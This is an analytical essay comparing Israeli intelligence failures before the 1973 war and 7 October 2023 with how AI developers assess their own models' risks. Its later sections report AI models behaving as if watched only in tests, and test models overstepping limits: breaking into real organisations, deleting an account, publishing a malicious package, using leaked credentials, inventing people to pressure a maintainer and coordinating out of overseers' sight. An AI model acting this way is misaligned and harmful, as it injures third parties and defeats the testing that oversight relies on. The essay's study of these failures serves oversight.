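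On 27 September 2023 AMAN and Shin Bet briefed the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The Jerusalem Post quotes a summary of the meeting. AMAN's representatives told him that Hamas was applying "controlled pressure" to improve Gaza's economy and did not want an escalation. Ronen Bar, the head of Shin Bet, said that Hamas very much did not want a round of fighting. Yoav Gallant, the defence minister, agreed and recommended working towards a long-term arrangement with Hamas.

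Netanyahu's office chose and published this document, with others, to support his claim that the security services had misread Hamas. In *השורות שנתניהו השמיט - נחשפות*, an investigation for the Israeli news site ynet, Bergman and Robovich (2026) compared his selection with the originals and found that it left out advice he had not followed. For example, his version of a 3 October document kept the judgment that Hamas was growing stronger only at a "moderate slope", but omitted a recommendation by Amit Saar, the head of AMAN's research division, to keep precision missiles out of Gaza even if that meant a day of fighting. In April, Bar and the Chief of Staff, Herzi Halevi, had recommended killing Hamas leaders in Gaza. In May, Netanyahu told the cabinet that Israel had no interest in a campaign against Hamas.

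Saar had also written to Netanyahu in March and July. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israeli Intelligence Predicted Hamas Attack, Netanyahu Ignored Warning*, he warned that Israel's internal crisis over judicial reform was encouraging Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas to risk attacking, perhaps together. The headline goes too far, because Saar was warning of a greater danger of war in general, not of an invasion from Gaza.

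AMAN did not stick to this view of the crisis either. In a report of 14 September, it argued that the turmoil made Israel look "unpredictable and dangerous" to Hamas, which therefore preferred quiet. In July it had treated the same crisis as a reason to expect an attack, so it did not have much of a theory about what Hamas would do.

### A belief that suited the government

In 1973 AMAN supplied a theory that Meir and Dayan found easy to accept. In 2023, according to Roll, the belief that Hamas was deterred came in considerable part from the politicians. The leaders who had governed almost continuously since 2009 thought that Hamas valued its rule over Gaza too much to risk a war. Hamas's rule was also useful to them because, with Gaza under Hamas and parts of the West Bank under the rival Palestinian Authority, they could argue that negotiating with either over land and statehood was pointless.

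Bergman and Robovich found support for this in a paper that Netanyahu's own staff wrote after the attack. The paper said the earlier policy was to preserve Hamas as an effective governing authority that Israel could deal with, "restrained and restraining", and to give up the aim of defeating it militarily. Bergman and Robovich also report that in July 2023 Netanyahu rejected a more aggressive strategy that Bar had proposed.

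This is good evidence about the policy, because his staff had no obvious reason to invent it. It does not show that ministers told analysts what to conclude. But a government that wanted to keep Hamas in power had good reason to welcome the assessment that Hamas wanted quiet, and little reason to ask what it was based on. Similarly, Stein (2024) argues that the usual psychological and organisational explanations of surprise attacks need to include leaders' worldviews and the priorities that follow from them.

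A prime minister can also hold information that the agencies lack. In September 2026 Israeli media reported that the president of the United Arab Emirates had warned Netanyahu before the attack. Kalo (2026), in *המודיעין והקברניט*, treats the reports as unconfirmed, but points out that Meir passed King Hussein's warning on to her intelligence services. If Netanyahu received a warning and kept it to himself, the agencies could not have used it, however many of them shared the task of assessment.

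### What Israel knew of the plan

Israel had Hamas's invasion plan, which it called "Jericho Wall". Zitun, in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, writes that the plan reached Israeli intelligence in 2018, while JNS says AMAN obtained it in 2022. The two accounts probably describe successive versions. AMAN dismissed the plan as unrealistic. Ynetnews reports that Halevi first heard of it two weeks after the war began, although he had earlier headed both AMAN and Southern Command.

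The IDF published parts of its review of the failure in February 2025. According to the army's summary, quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), the IDF had assumed that Hamas "was neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war". The reviewers found that AMAN had concentrated on Hamas's rockets and done too little research on Hamas as an army. The reviewers, quoted by Zitun, described "an illusion of certainty" that arose because analysts looked for explanations that fitted the prevailing view and AMAN's culture favoured harmony over debate.

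Hamas worked to strengthen that illusion. According to Bergman and Robovich, it drew up a deception plan in 2016 to make Israel believe that even visible preparations were not for a real attack. Its fighters trained noisily and in the open, which the Israelis took for showing off. On Yom Kippur in 2022, about a hundred SIM cards were switched on in Gaza, and no attack followed. Egypt's exercises on the canal had worked in much the same way before the 1973 war.

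Hamas also came close to invading in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. According to The Jerusalem Post, AMAN learned of this only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners. Each time, Israel saw nothing unusual, or nothing it thought important, and no attack came, which seemed to confirm that Hamas was deterred. In May 1973, by contrast, Israel's leaders knew there had been an alarm that needed explaining.

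Shin Bet published its own findings in March 2025. It had known of Hamas's attack plan since 2018 and, according to Michigan Public (2025), had not thought it a realistic threat. The Jerusalem Post reports that Shin Bet admitted to trusting the IDF's border fence too much and to fearing that pressure on Hamas might start an unnecessary war. It had also suspected that Hamas was concentrating on the West Bank, where there was an unusual attack on 5 October. Its investigators also blamed government policies, including letting Qatari money reach Hamas.

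Both services were investigating themselves, and Shin Bet's public report ran to only eight pages. Their admissions are more convincing than their criticisms of others. Each admitted that it had the plan and did not believe it, and neither had any reason to make that up.

### The people who objected

The best-documented dissenter is "V", a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, AMAN's signals intelligence unit. Shortly before the attack, V emailed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and other senior officers about the invasion plan. IDA, an American research institute, quotes the email: "It is no longer a plan only on paper." A lieutenant colonel in intelligence answered V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

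On 19 September the Gaza Division, the army formation on the border, circulated a paper on Hamas's training for a large raid in which it would take 200 to 250 hostages. The Jewish Chronicle, citing the Israeli broadcaster Kan, reports that at least some senior intelligence officers knew of the paper. Soldiers who watched the border on screens had also reported suspicious activity.

The Review Department, AMAN's official devil's advocate, also objected. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* describes four attempts by its head:

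- On 21 September he wrote that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, and challenged the view that it wanted quiet.
- On 26 September he wrote again. Both notes went to decision-makers in the army and the government.
- The same day he made his case at AMAN's annual strategic assessment.
- On 27 September he repeated it at a weekly discussion with AMAN's director.

His last attempt came on the same day that AMAN told Netanyahu that Hamas did not want an escalation.

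The account comes from a letter he wrote in December 2023, when he had good reason to stress his warnings. But the two notes had many recipients who could have contradicted him. If he is right, the department did what its founders intended, and his dissent circulated much more widely than Siman-Tov's papers did in 1973.

His argument, however, was about motive. He thought Hamas would act because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. The letter's account of his case doesn't mention Jericho Wall or the hostage training. V and the Gaza Division had evidence of Hamas's preparations, and he had a reason why it might use them soon, but nobody seems to have put the two together for ministers. Ministers could also treat his notes as routine, since his job was to disagree.

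### The final night

AMAN and Southern Command received at least five warning signs during the night of 6 October. *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) lists them from findings that the military censor cleared in November 2026. Dozens of SIM cards came on across Gaza. Hamas's rocket units moved in unusual ways, and its anti-tank units changed their deployment. Senior Hamas figures behaved suspiciously. Movement occurred near a bunker belonging to Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing, and Israeli intelligence detected Deif entering an underground emergency shelter.

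Officers considered the signs one at a time and found an explanation for each. An invented example shows how much this can understate the risk. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and that each of five signs is twice as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign doubles the odds to 2 to 99, or about 2%, and an officer can reasonably decide not to act that night. Five independent signs double the odds five times, to 32 to 99, or about 24%.

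The five signs may not have been independent. A Hamas drill, which the Israelis did consider, could have caused them all, and then five signs would mean little more than one. But the Israelis could have weighed a drill, as a single explanation for the whole pattern, against the plan they already had. Explaining each sign separately as innocent requires five coincidences on the same night.

At about one in the morning Shin Bet issued an assessment that Hamas was not interested in an escalation, according to Israel National News. JNS's *IDF was aware of ‘unusual’ Hamas activity hours before Oct. 7 attack* reports a "wide consensus" against raising the alert, partly to protect intelligence sources. At 5.15, a little over an hour before the rockets came, Bar rated the chance of a broad campaign as low. The leading assumption among security officials was that Hamas was afraid of an Israeli attack.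 AMAN had reached the same conclusion about Egypt on 5 October 1973. The officials kept readiness at a medium level and out of sight to avoid provoking Hamas by mistake.

The army says it told the offices of Netanyahu and Gallant about the developments, but their military secretaries did not wake them. Netanyahu disputes this and claims that someone later added the mention of his office to the documents. Either way, no minister had to decide anything that night, whereas in 1973 Meir had a morning to call up the reserves.

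### Roll's comparison with 1973

Roll finds that in both 1973 and 2023 the evidence against the prevailing view was plentiful and that more authoritative people overruled those who pointed to it. He also sees three differences: in 2023 no single agency had the mandate to assess Gaza, no senior figure had spent months promoting a different view, and Israel had no source as valuable as the one that gave the warning in 1973.

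| | 1973 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Official assessors | AMAN | AMAN and Shin Bet |
| Senior dissent | Zamir voiced doubts from December 1972 | The head of the Review Department objected from 21 September |
| Best source | Marwan, who gave about ten hours' warning | None comparable |
| The enemy's plan | AMAN knew much of it | AMAN and Shin Bet had it and thought it unrealistic |
| The day before | Leaders discussed war and raised the alert | Leaders did not expect an attack |

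Roll probably overstates the second difference. Zamir had doubts, but he admitted that he did not really expect war, which falls short of promoting an alternative view for months. Bar was closer to being a senior dissenter in 2023 than Roll allows, since he wanted a tougher strategy and warned in September that the security situation was grave. But he did not predict an invasion, and ten days before it he agreed with AMAN about what Hamas wanted.

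In *50 years and one day* (Milshtein 2026), Bar-Joseph says that many people inside AMAN warned of the danger in 1973 and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. If he is right, telling ministers what the analysts really thought might have worked in 1973 but would have done little good in 2023, because most of the analysts agreed with their director.

### Did pluralism fail, or did Israel not have it?

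One could conclude from 2023 that having several assessment bodies does not help. Shin Bet had its own staff, its own reports and a direct line to the prime minister, and it made the same mistake as AMAN. The Review Department gave the country's leaders a contrary view, but it changed nothing. The cases of Washington's agencies in 1973 and Israel's estimates of Iraq's weapons in 2003 support the same conclusion.

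The other reading is that Israel formally had two assessors, but their errors were so closely correlated that the second added very little. Shin Bet's distinctive contribution should have been its agents in Gaza, but it had trouble recruiting them. Unit 8200 gave Gaza a low priority, and in May 2023 Southern Command's intelligence officer complained that it was collecting too little there. Both services therefore had little evidence to work from, and both worked under the same policy. The Hebrew version of Milshtein's article describes an "echo chamber" of politicians, security chiefs, journalists and academics in which the belief about Hamas grew.

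This reading fits the evidence better, but it is a little too convenient, because whenever several bodies agree and turn out to be wrong, someone can say they were not really independent. The claim is useful only if it could have been checked beforehand, and in this case it could. In the summer of 2023, anyone with access could have asked how many reports from Gaza Shin Bet had that AMAN did not, and when the two had last disagreed about what Hamas intended. If Shin Bet had few such reports and the two had not disagreed recently, that would have been a reason to count their agreement as one opinion.

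Giving a second agency a mandate did not prevent the surprise, and it may have done some harm. Shin Bet's investigators criticised the division of responsibility with the IDF. In *There was no focal point on Oct. 7*, a former commander of Unit 8200 told Lappin that the lack of a central mechanism for raising the alarm was a critical factor. Shin Bet also felt safer because the army had a fence. If one agency had been in charge, nobody would have assumed that another was covering the gap. But that agency would have been AMAN, so a monopoly would probably not have prevented the surprise either.

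### Reform and the missing inquiry

AMAN's director resigned in 2024. His successor, Shlomi Binder, adopted recommendations to revise AMAN's warning models and expand its collection units, and he strengthened the Review Department. The department is still under AMAN's director, and AMAN remains the leading national assessor. The former deputy foreign minister who criticised that arrangement in The Jerusalem Post wants a separate body with its own legal status that would see raw reports from every service and report to ministers and the Knesset as well as the prime minister.

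In November 2025 a panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman published a broader review, based on 25 earlier inquiries and interviews with 80 officials. Lappin reports that the panel named six main causes, including the failure to deal with Jericho Wall. Roni Numa, another retired general, then examined how AMAN had handled the plan. In June 2026 he said he was stunned that serious people had thought speech-to-text software could replace radio operators who understood Arabic and its culture. Ben-Porat's unit had also been weak in Arabic in 1973.

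Milshtein, a specialist on Palestinian politics, thinks Israel's understanding of its enemies has not improved much since the attack. He also notes that the order of the inquiries has reversed since 1973, when a state commission investigated quickly and AMAN neglected to study itself. After the 2023 attack, the services studied themselves at length, and Israel went three years without a state commission.

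The dispute was mainly about who would choose the inquiry's members. The president of the Supreme Court appoints the members of a state commission. Netanyahu wanted politicians to appoint them instead, and in July 2026 his coalition passed the first reading of a bill for a six-member committee while the opposition boycotted the vote (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*).

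Elections on 27 October 2026 changed the balance in the Knesset. On 25 November, the new Knesset voted 65 to 50 in a preliminary reading for a state commission, Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026) reports. The bill came from the party of Gadi Eisenkot, who was trying to form a government while Netanyahu stayed on as caretaker. The commission would have five members and issue an interim report within a year. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) gives its budget as seven million shekels. According to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot advances October 7 state inquiry bill amid unity government talks* (2026), it would examine Netanyahu's part in the events before the attack.

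Eisenkot also has a stake, because he was Chief of Staff in 2018, when Israel first learned of Hamas's plan. After the November vote, the bill still had to go through a committee and three more readings.

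## How AI developers assess the risks of their own models

AI companies assess the risks of their own models largely because they have the models, the data and most of the specialists. The newest models from frontier companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could help people build biological weapons or break into computer networks, and might also do harm that nobody asked for. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it for these dangers and decides whether the precautions are good enough.

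Developers describe this work in two main kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangers it will test for, which results would be alarming and how it would respond to them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one. A developer publishes a system card with a particular model, giving the test results and its judgment of the risks. If a body that the developer does not own or run also examines the model, that examination is called a third-party assessment.

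### The release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Fable is open to everyone, but many questions about biology and cybersecurity go to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

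The system card covers risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and the automation of AI research. Automated research is included because it could make AI development too fast for people to supervise.

For biology, the card reports a trial in which participants had 16 hours for a task with two versions, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the September model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were.

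Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each new model card at length, agreed but wanted to know what number would have crossed the threshold. Similarly, when Egypt received Mirage jets in the spring of 1973, AMAN had not said beforehand how many would be enough. The time saved in the trial is worrying and the feasibility score is reassuring, so the conclusion depends heavily on who decides how to weigh them.

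METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, helped Anthropic assess whether Mythos 5.2 could automate research. METR (2026) worked unpaid. It could run its own tests on the model through the interface that customers' software uses, and Anthropic gave it some information, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It found the model substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

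METR (2026) had only ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and supplemented this with a few tests of its own. It also had ten business days for Opus 5.5.

METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September. METR then completed a separate study with much more inside information, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and now refers readers to it for the broader picture. According to Mowshowitz, the study estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. He therefore objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

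Anthropic wrote that threshold and had only recently changed it. Its *Risk Report* (2026), a longer assessment published in August, lists new versions of the thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold, since an old one can turn out to measure the wrong thing, and Anthropic did announce the changes. Still, a developer that can change a threshold as its models approach it could use that power to avoid crossing it.

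Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour to assess misalignment, and the card also has a section on tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic judged that the risk remained "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed.

AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern at AISI and elsewhere in the British government. Four weeks earlier, AISI had published an unflattering report about Mythos 5. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 test runs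 and affected real organizations. The timing may be a coincidence, but AISI could test the new model before release only if Anthropic gave it access.

Anthropic also made the decision to release. The 2024 and 2025 versions of its framework gave such decisions to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who is also an employee. Mowshowitz describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", though he thinks the decisions are mostly good.

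OpenAI and Google each wrote their own framework for assessing their models' risks, and the 2025 versions of both left the final judgment to people inside the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide.

Results from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are hard to compare. A table on Anthropic's product page sets its new models beside OpenAI's GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 4. On one cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and GPT-6 Cyber 61%, but according to a footnote, the companies' scores come from different tasks. Gemini 4 has no score. A minister could not tell from this table which of the three would be most dangerous in a hacker's hands.

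### When a model recognises the test

In some of Anthropic's tests, a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the test could have revealed bad behaviour. The special means had a similar weakness, since the silence of these listening devices reassured Elazar and Dayan while the devices were switched off.

Anthropic checks its audits for signs that a model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. An investigator reviews each transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far that awareness shaped what the model did. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and criticises Anthropic for offering little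 or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour.

Suppose a developer tests a model in 1,000 simulated situations, 100 of which give it a chance to do serious harm. The model does the harm one time in 20 when it thinks the chance is real, but never when it recognises a test. It recognises 43% of the 1,000 situations as tests. If it fails to recognise *n* of the 100 harmful opportunities as tests, the probability that the developer sees it do harm at least once is 1 − 0.95^*n*.

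| Dangerous situations the model recognises | Dangerous situations that still test it | Chance that the audit catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 100 | 99% |
| 43 of 100 | 57 | 95% |
| 95 of 100 | 5 | 23% |

The overall rate could be 43% in all three rows, because the model could recognise more or fewer of the 900 harmless situations as tests. If it recognises tests at random, the audit still works well. If it mostly recognises the dangerous situations, perhaps because a perfect opportunity for a crime looks staged, the audit will probably miss the problem. Outsiders therefore need to know much more than the overall percentage.

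In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. A second assessor would not necessarily solve this problem, since a model that recognizes Anthropic's tests may also recognize AISI's.

### Is this a monopoly?

AI developers do not have an exclusive mandate like AMAN's. AISI exists to assess AI models, METR does so by choice, and anyone may study Fable 5.2 now that it is on sale. But only Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed Anthropic's thresholds. METR (2026) stated that its testing of Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any of those thresholds.

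Developers have much more control over the evidence than AMAN had. AMAN could not stop the Mossad from running agents in Egypt, and Siman-Tov could watch the canal for himself. Before an AI model is released, an outside assessor depends on the developer for almost all the evidence. After the release, outsiders can test the public version, but they still can't see how the developer trained the model, what its employees do with it or which stronger models it keeps for itself.

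Developers can also limit what outsiders publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. In METR's later study of research at Anthropic, the company used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

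Governments and the public also hear from assessors other than the developer. METR publishes on its own website, and AISI is part of a government. Two days after the release, Mowshowitz told his readers that Anthropic was wrong about a threshold, whereas Meir's cabinet never heard from AMAN's dissenting analysts. The developer still has the advantage of speaking first and at greatest length. METR's summary for Mythos 5.2 appeared in Anthropic's card after Anthropic had the chance to edit it, although METR approved the final text.

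AMAN's monopoly came mainly from its mandate and from being the only service whose estimate officially reached ministers, whereas an AI developer's comes mainly from having evidence that others lack. Appointing another assessor and letting it publish would therefore help less with AI than it might have helped Israel in 1973, unless the assessor could also see the developer's evidence.

### What the law requires

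The European Union comes closest to requiring outside assessment. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect society as a whole. A developer can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code of practice, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done. Signatories promise to test such models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too.

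The code exempts a signatory from using outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exemption could matter a good deal while few organizations can do the work. Signatories also send their frameworks and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, so a public authority sees more than the public does. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026.

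California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the report released with a new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what would count as a violation is legally unclear.

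New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. It requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require them to hire an outside auditor.

As of December 2026, neither American state requires developers to accept an outside assessment, and the European code requires one only of companies that sign it. California's rule has some value, because a developer that used no outside assessors would have to say so. But although the rule requires developers to keep their promises, it lets them decide what to promise.

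### What developers promise in their frameworks

To measure those promises, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

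Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Independent oversight was among the weakest areas. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, employees who are independent of the people whose work they check. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Most companies scored close to zero for committing to look for dangers they had not already thought of.

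The low scores should be read with some care. Stelling and colleagues did the study for SaferAI, which had scored such frameworks before, and took their criteria from a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped write. They also scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. A company could invite METR in for every release without having promised to. But a company can easily drop a practice it hasn't committed to in writing, as AISI found in September.

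All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, which left these terms as vague as AMAN's "low probability".

### The case for self-assessment

Developers know their models best. Anthropic's staff watched Mythos 5.2 being trained and had used it for weeks, and even METR relied heavily on their reports. An outsider with ten business days can easily miss an ability that takes months to discover. This is a strong argument for having developers do most of the testing, but a weaker one for letting them interpret the results alone. AMAN knew more about the Egyptian army than anyone else in Israel and still misjudged the likelihood of war.

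A related but weaker argument for developers assessing their own models is that they have better access. A developer can test unfinished models and follow how its employees use them, while outsiders usually cannot because the developer has not let them. METR's second study of Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders more access when it wants to.

Secrecy is a more serious concern. A full account of how a model helps with biology could be useful to someone planning an attack. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's study as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and if rapid progress is itself dangerous, there is a safety reason for those redactions as well as a commercial one. But secrecy only justifies limiting what assessors publish, and they can still be allowed to see the confidential material. AMAN was right to guard the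 special means, but Zeira could have told Elazar that the devices were off without making it public.

There is also a case for holding the builder of a dangerous product responsible for it. If an official body approved every model, developers might test less carefully and blame the inspector when something went wrong. Israel had a similar problem in 2023, when Shin Bet relied on the army's fence. The law can address this by keeping the developer liable whatever the assessor concludes, much as company directors remain responsible for accounts that an auditor has signed.

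### The case against it

A developer earns nothing from a model it holds back, and a delay gives its competitors time to overtake it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks. At that pace, a worrying result just before a launch is very unwelcome. This pressure can bias an assessment without anyone lying, if people ask harder questions about the tests that would delay a release than about the ones that would allow it.

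A catastrophe could ruin the developer responsible, which gives it a reason to be careful. But it can lose only what it owns, and a biological attack could do far more harm than that. A firm that weighed only its own losses would therefore take more risk than the public would want. Anthropic already gives up some business for safety by sending Fable's customers to a weaker model when they ask about biology. Outside assessors also have interests. METR takes no fee under its agreement with Anthropic, but it needs the company's goodwill to keep testing its models.

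Anthropic's August report argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, partly because experience with earlier Anthropic models points that way. That is an uneventful record, like Zeira's after May 1973, and it would look much the same if Anthropic were unable to detect the problem. The other supporting claims are better, particularly the one based on training processes that researchers designed adversarially, since these at least give an assessment method the chance to fail. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may have caught some errors but is hardly an independent opinion, because Claude was judging whether models like itself are safe.

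Outside reviewers will not help if they share the insiders' blind spot, as US agencies shared AMAN's in 1973. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on Anthropic's information, so if that information was misleading, both probably reached wrong conclusions. However, Anthropic presents its argument as numbered claims with a list of limitations, which gives critics specific points to challenge. AMAN's review of 5 October 1973, by contrast, put its key assumption in a single sentence near the end.

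Critics also say that developers choose what to disclose. Anthropic has published many unflattering findings, including the 43% figure and the runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions. This counts in its favour, because a company that wanted only to reassure people would have left them out. But readers cannot tell from a disclosure alone how complete it is. Zeira's briefing on the morning before the war also included many alarming facts, but he did not mention that the special means had been off for most of the week.

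### The motives AMAN shared

AMAN had some of the same motives as an AI developer. Zeira, its director, wanted to protect secret sources and, after the spring of 1973, his reputation for calm. He also disliked causing expensive alarms. A developer's safety staff may be similarly reluctant to stop a launch that hundreds of colleagues have worked on, especially if the last danger they warned about did not materialize.

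Unlike AMAN, an AI developer makes money when its assessment is reassuring, and much of the harm from a mistake would fall on people who never bought its product. AMAN's budget did not depend on Egypt staying peaceful, and a military intelligence service usually has more to gain from exaggerating a threat than from playing it down. AMAN's officers also belonged to the army that would suffer first if they were wrong.

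Developers have a commercial motive that AMAN lacked, but the Israeli case suggests that removing it would not be enough to make their judgments reliable. Zeira had every ordinary reason to want to give the warning, and he still explained away the Egyptian army's buildup.

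## AI models that broke into real systems during tests in 2026

In the first seven months of 2026, models that Anthropic was testing broke into the computer systems of at least four real organizations. Anthropic had assumed that its tests were sealed off from the internet, and in one case took seven months to find out otherwise. It then investigated its own failure and published the results.

### The four break-ins

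All four incidents happened in exercises that measure how well a model can hack. The model has to attack a fictional company and find a secret on its network. The firm Irregular built the exercises. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, as is usual in tests of what a model can do.

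Anthropic described the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September:

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. It then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.
- In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional target. In the most aggressive run it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. Its written reasoning acknowledged that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise.
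- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it within the hour. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that inspect new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It searched the internet for another way to finish and got into one company's system. It stopped after recognising the company as real.

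The earliest of the last three incidents happened in April. The research model's run was probably in June, judging by its reasoning, which discusses whether the date could really be June 2026.

### How they came to light

Nobody noticed any of the break-ins at the time. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its records on 23 July. It stopped its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular and the three organizations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

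The fourth incident took longer to find because the hurried July search had missed some of the records. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate. It told the affected party, then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It reported finding no other case as serious.

Britain's AISI had a separate incident, also involving Mythos 5, and noticed it much sooner.

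| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic found it in August while preparing records for METR | 9 September |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model | April at the earliest | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure and found them by 24 July | 30 July |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | AISI's security staff saw unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July | 4 August |

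Anthropic took only six days to publish what it found in July, so most of the delay was in noticing the incidents. It had monitored some risky tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence and had overlooked tests run by outside firms.

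OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas Anthropic's used a connection left open by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents also coordinated the hack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Anthropic's models each worked alone.

### The British tests

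AISI had deliberately given the models internet access because a human attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

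AISI had no commercial reason to play down the danger, but it had decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AMAN's conception went out of date in much the same way after Sadat changed his war plan. AISI also admitted that its general security monitoring had caught the problem, not anything it had built to watch the models.

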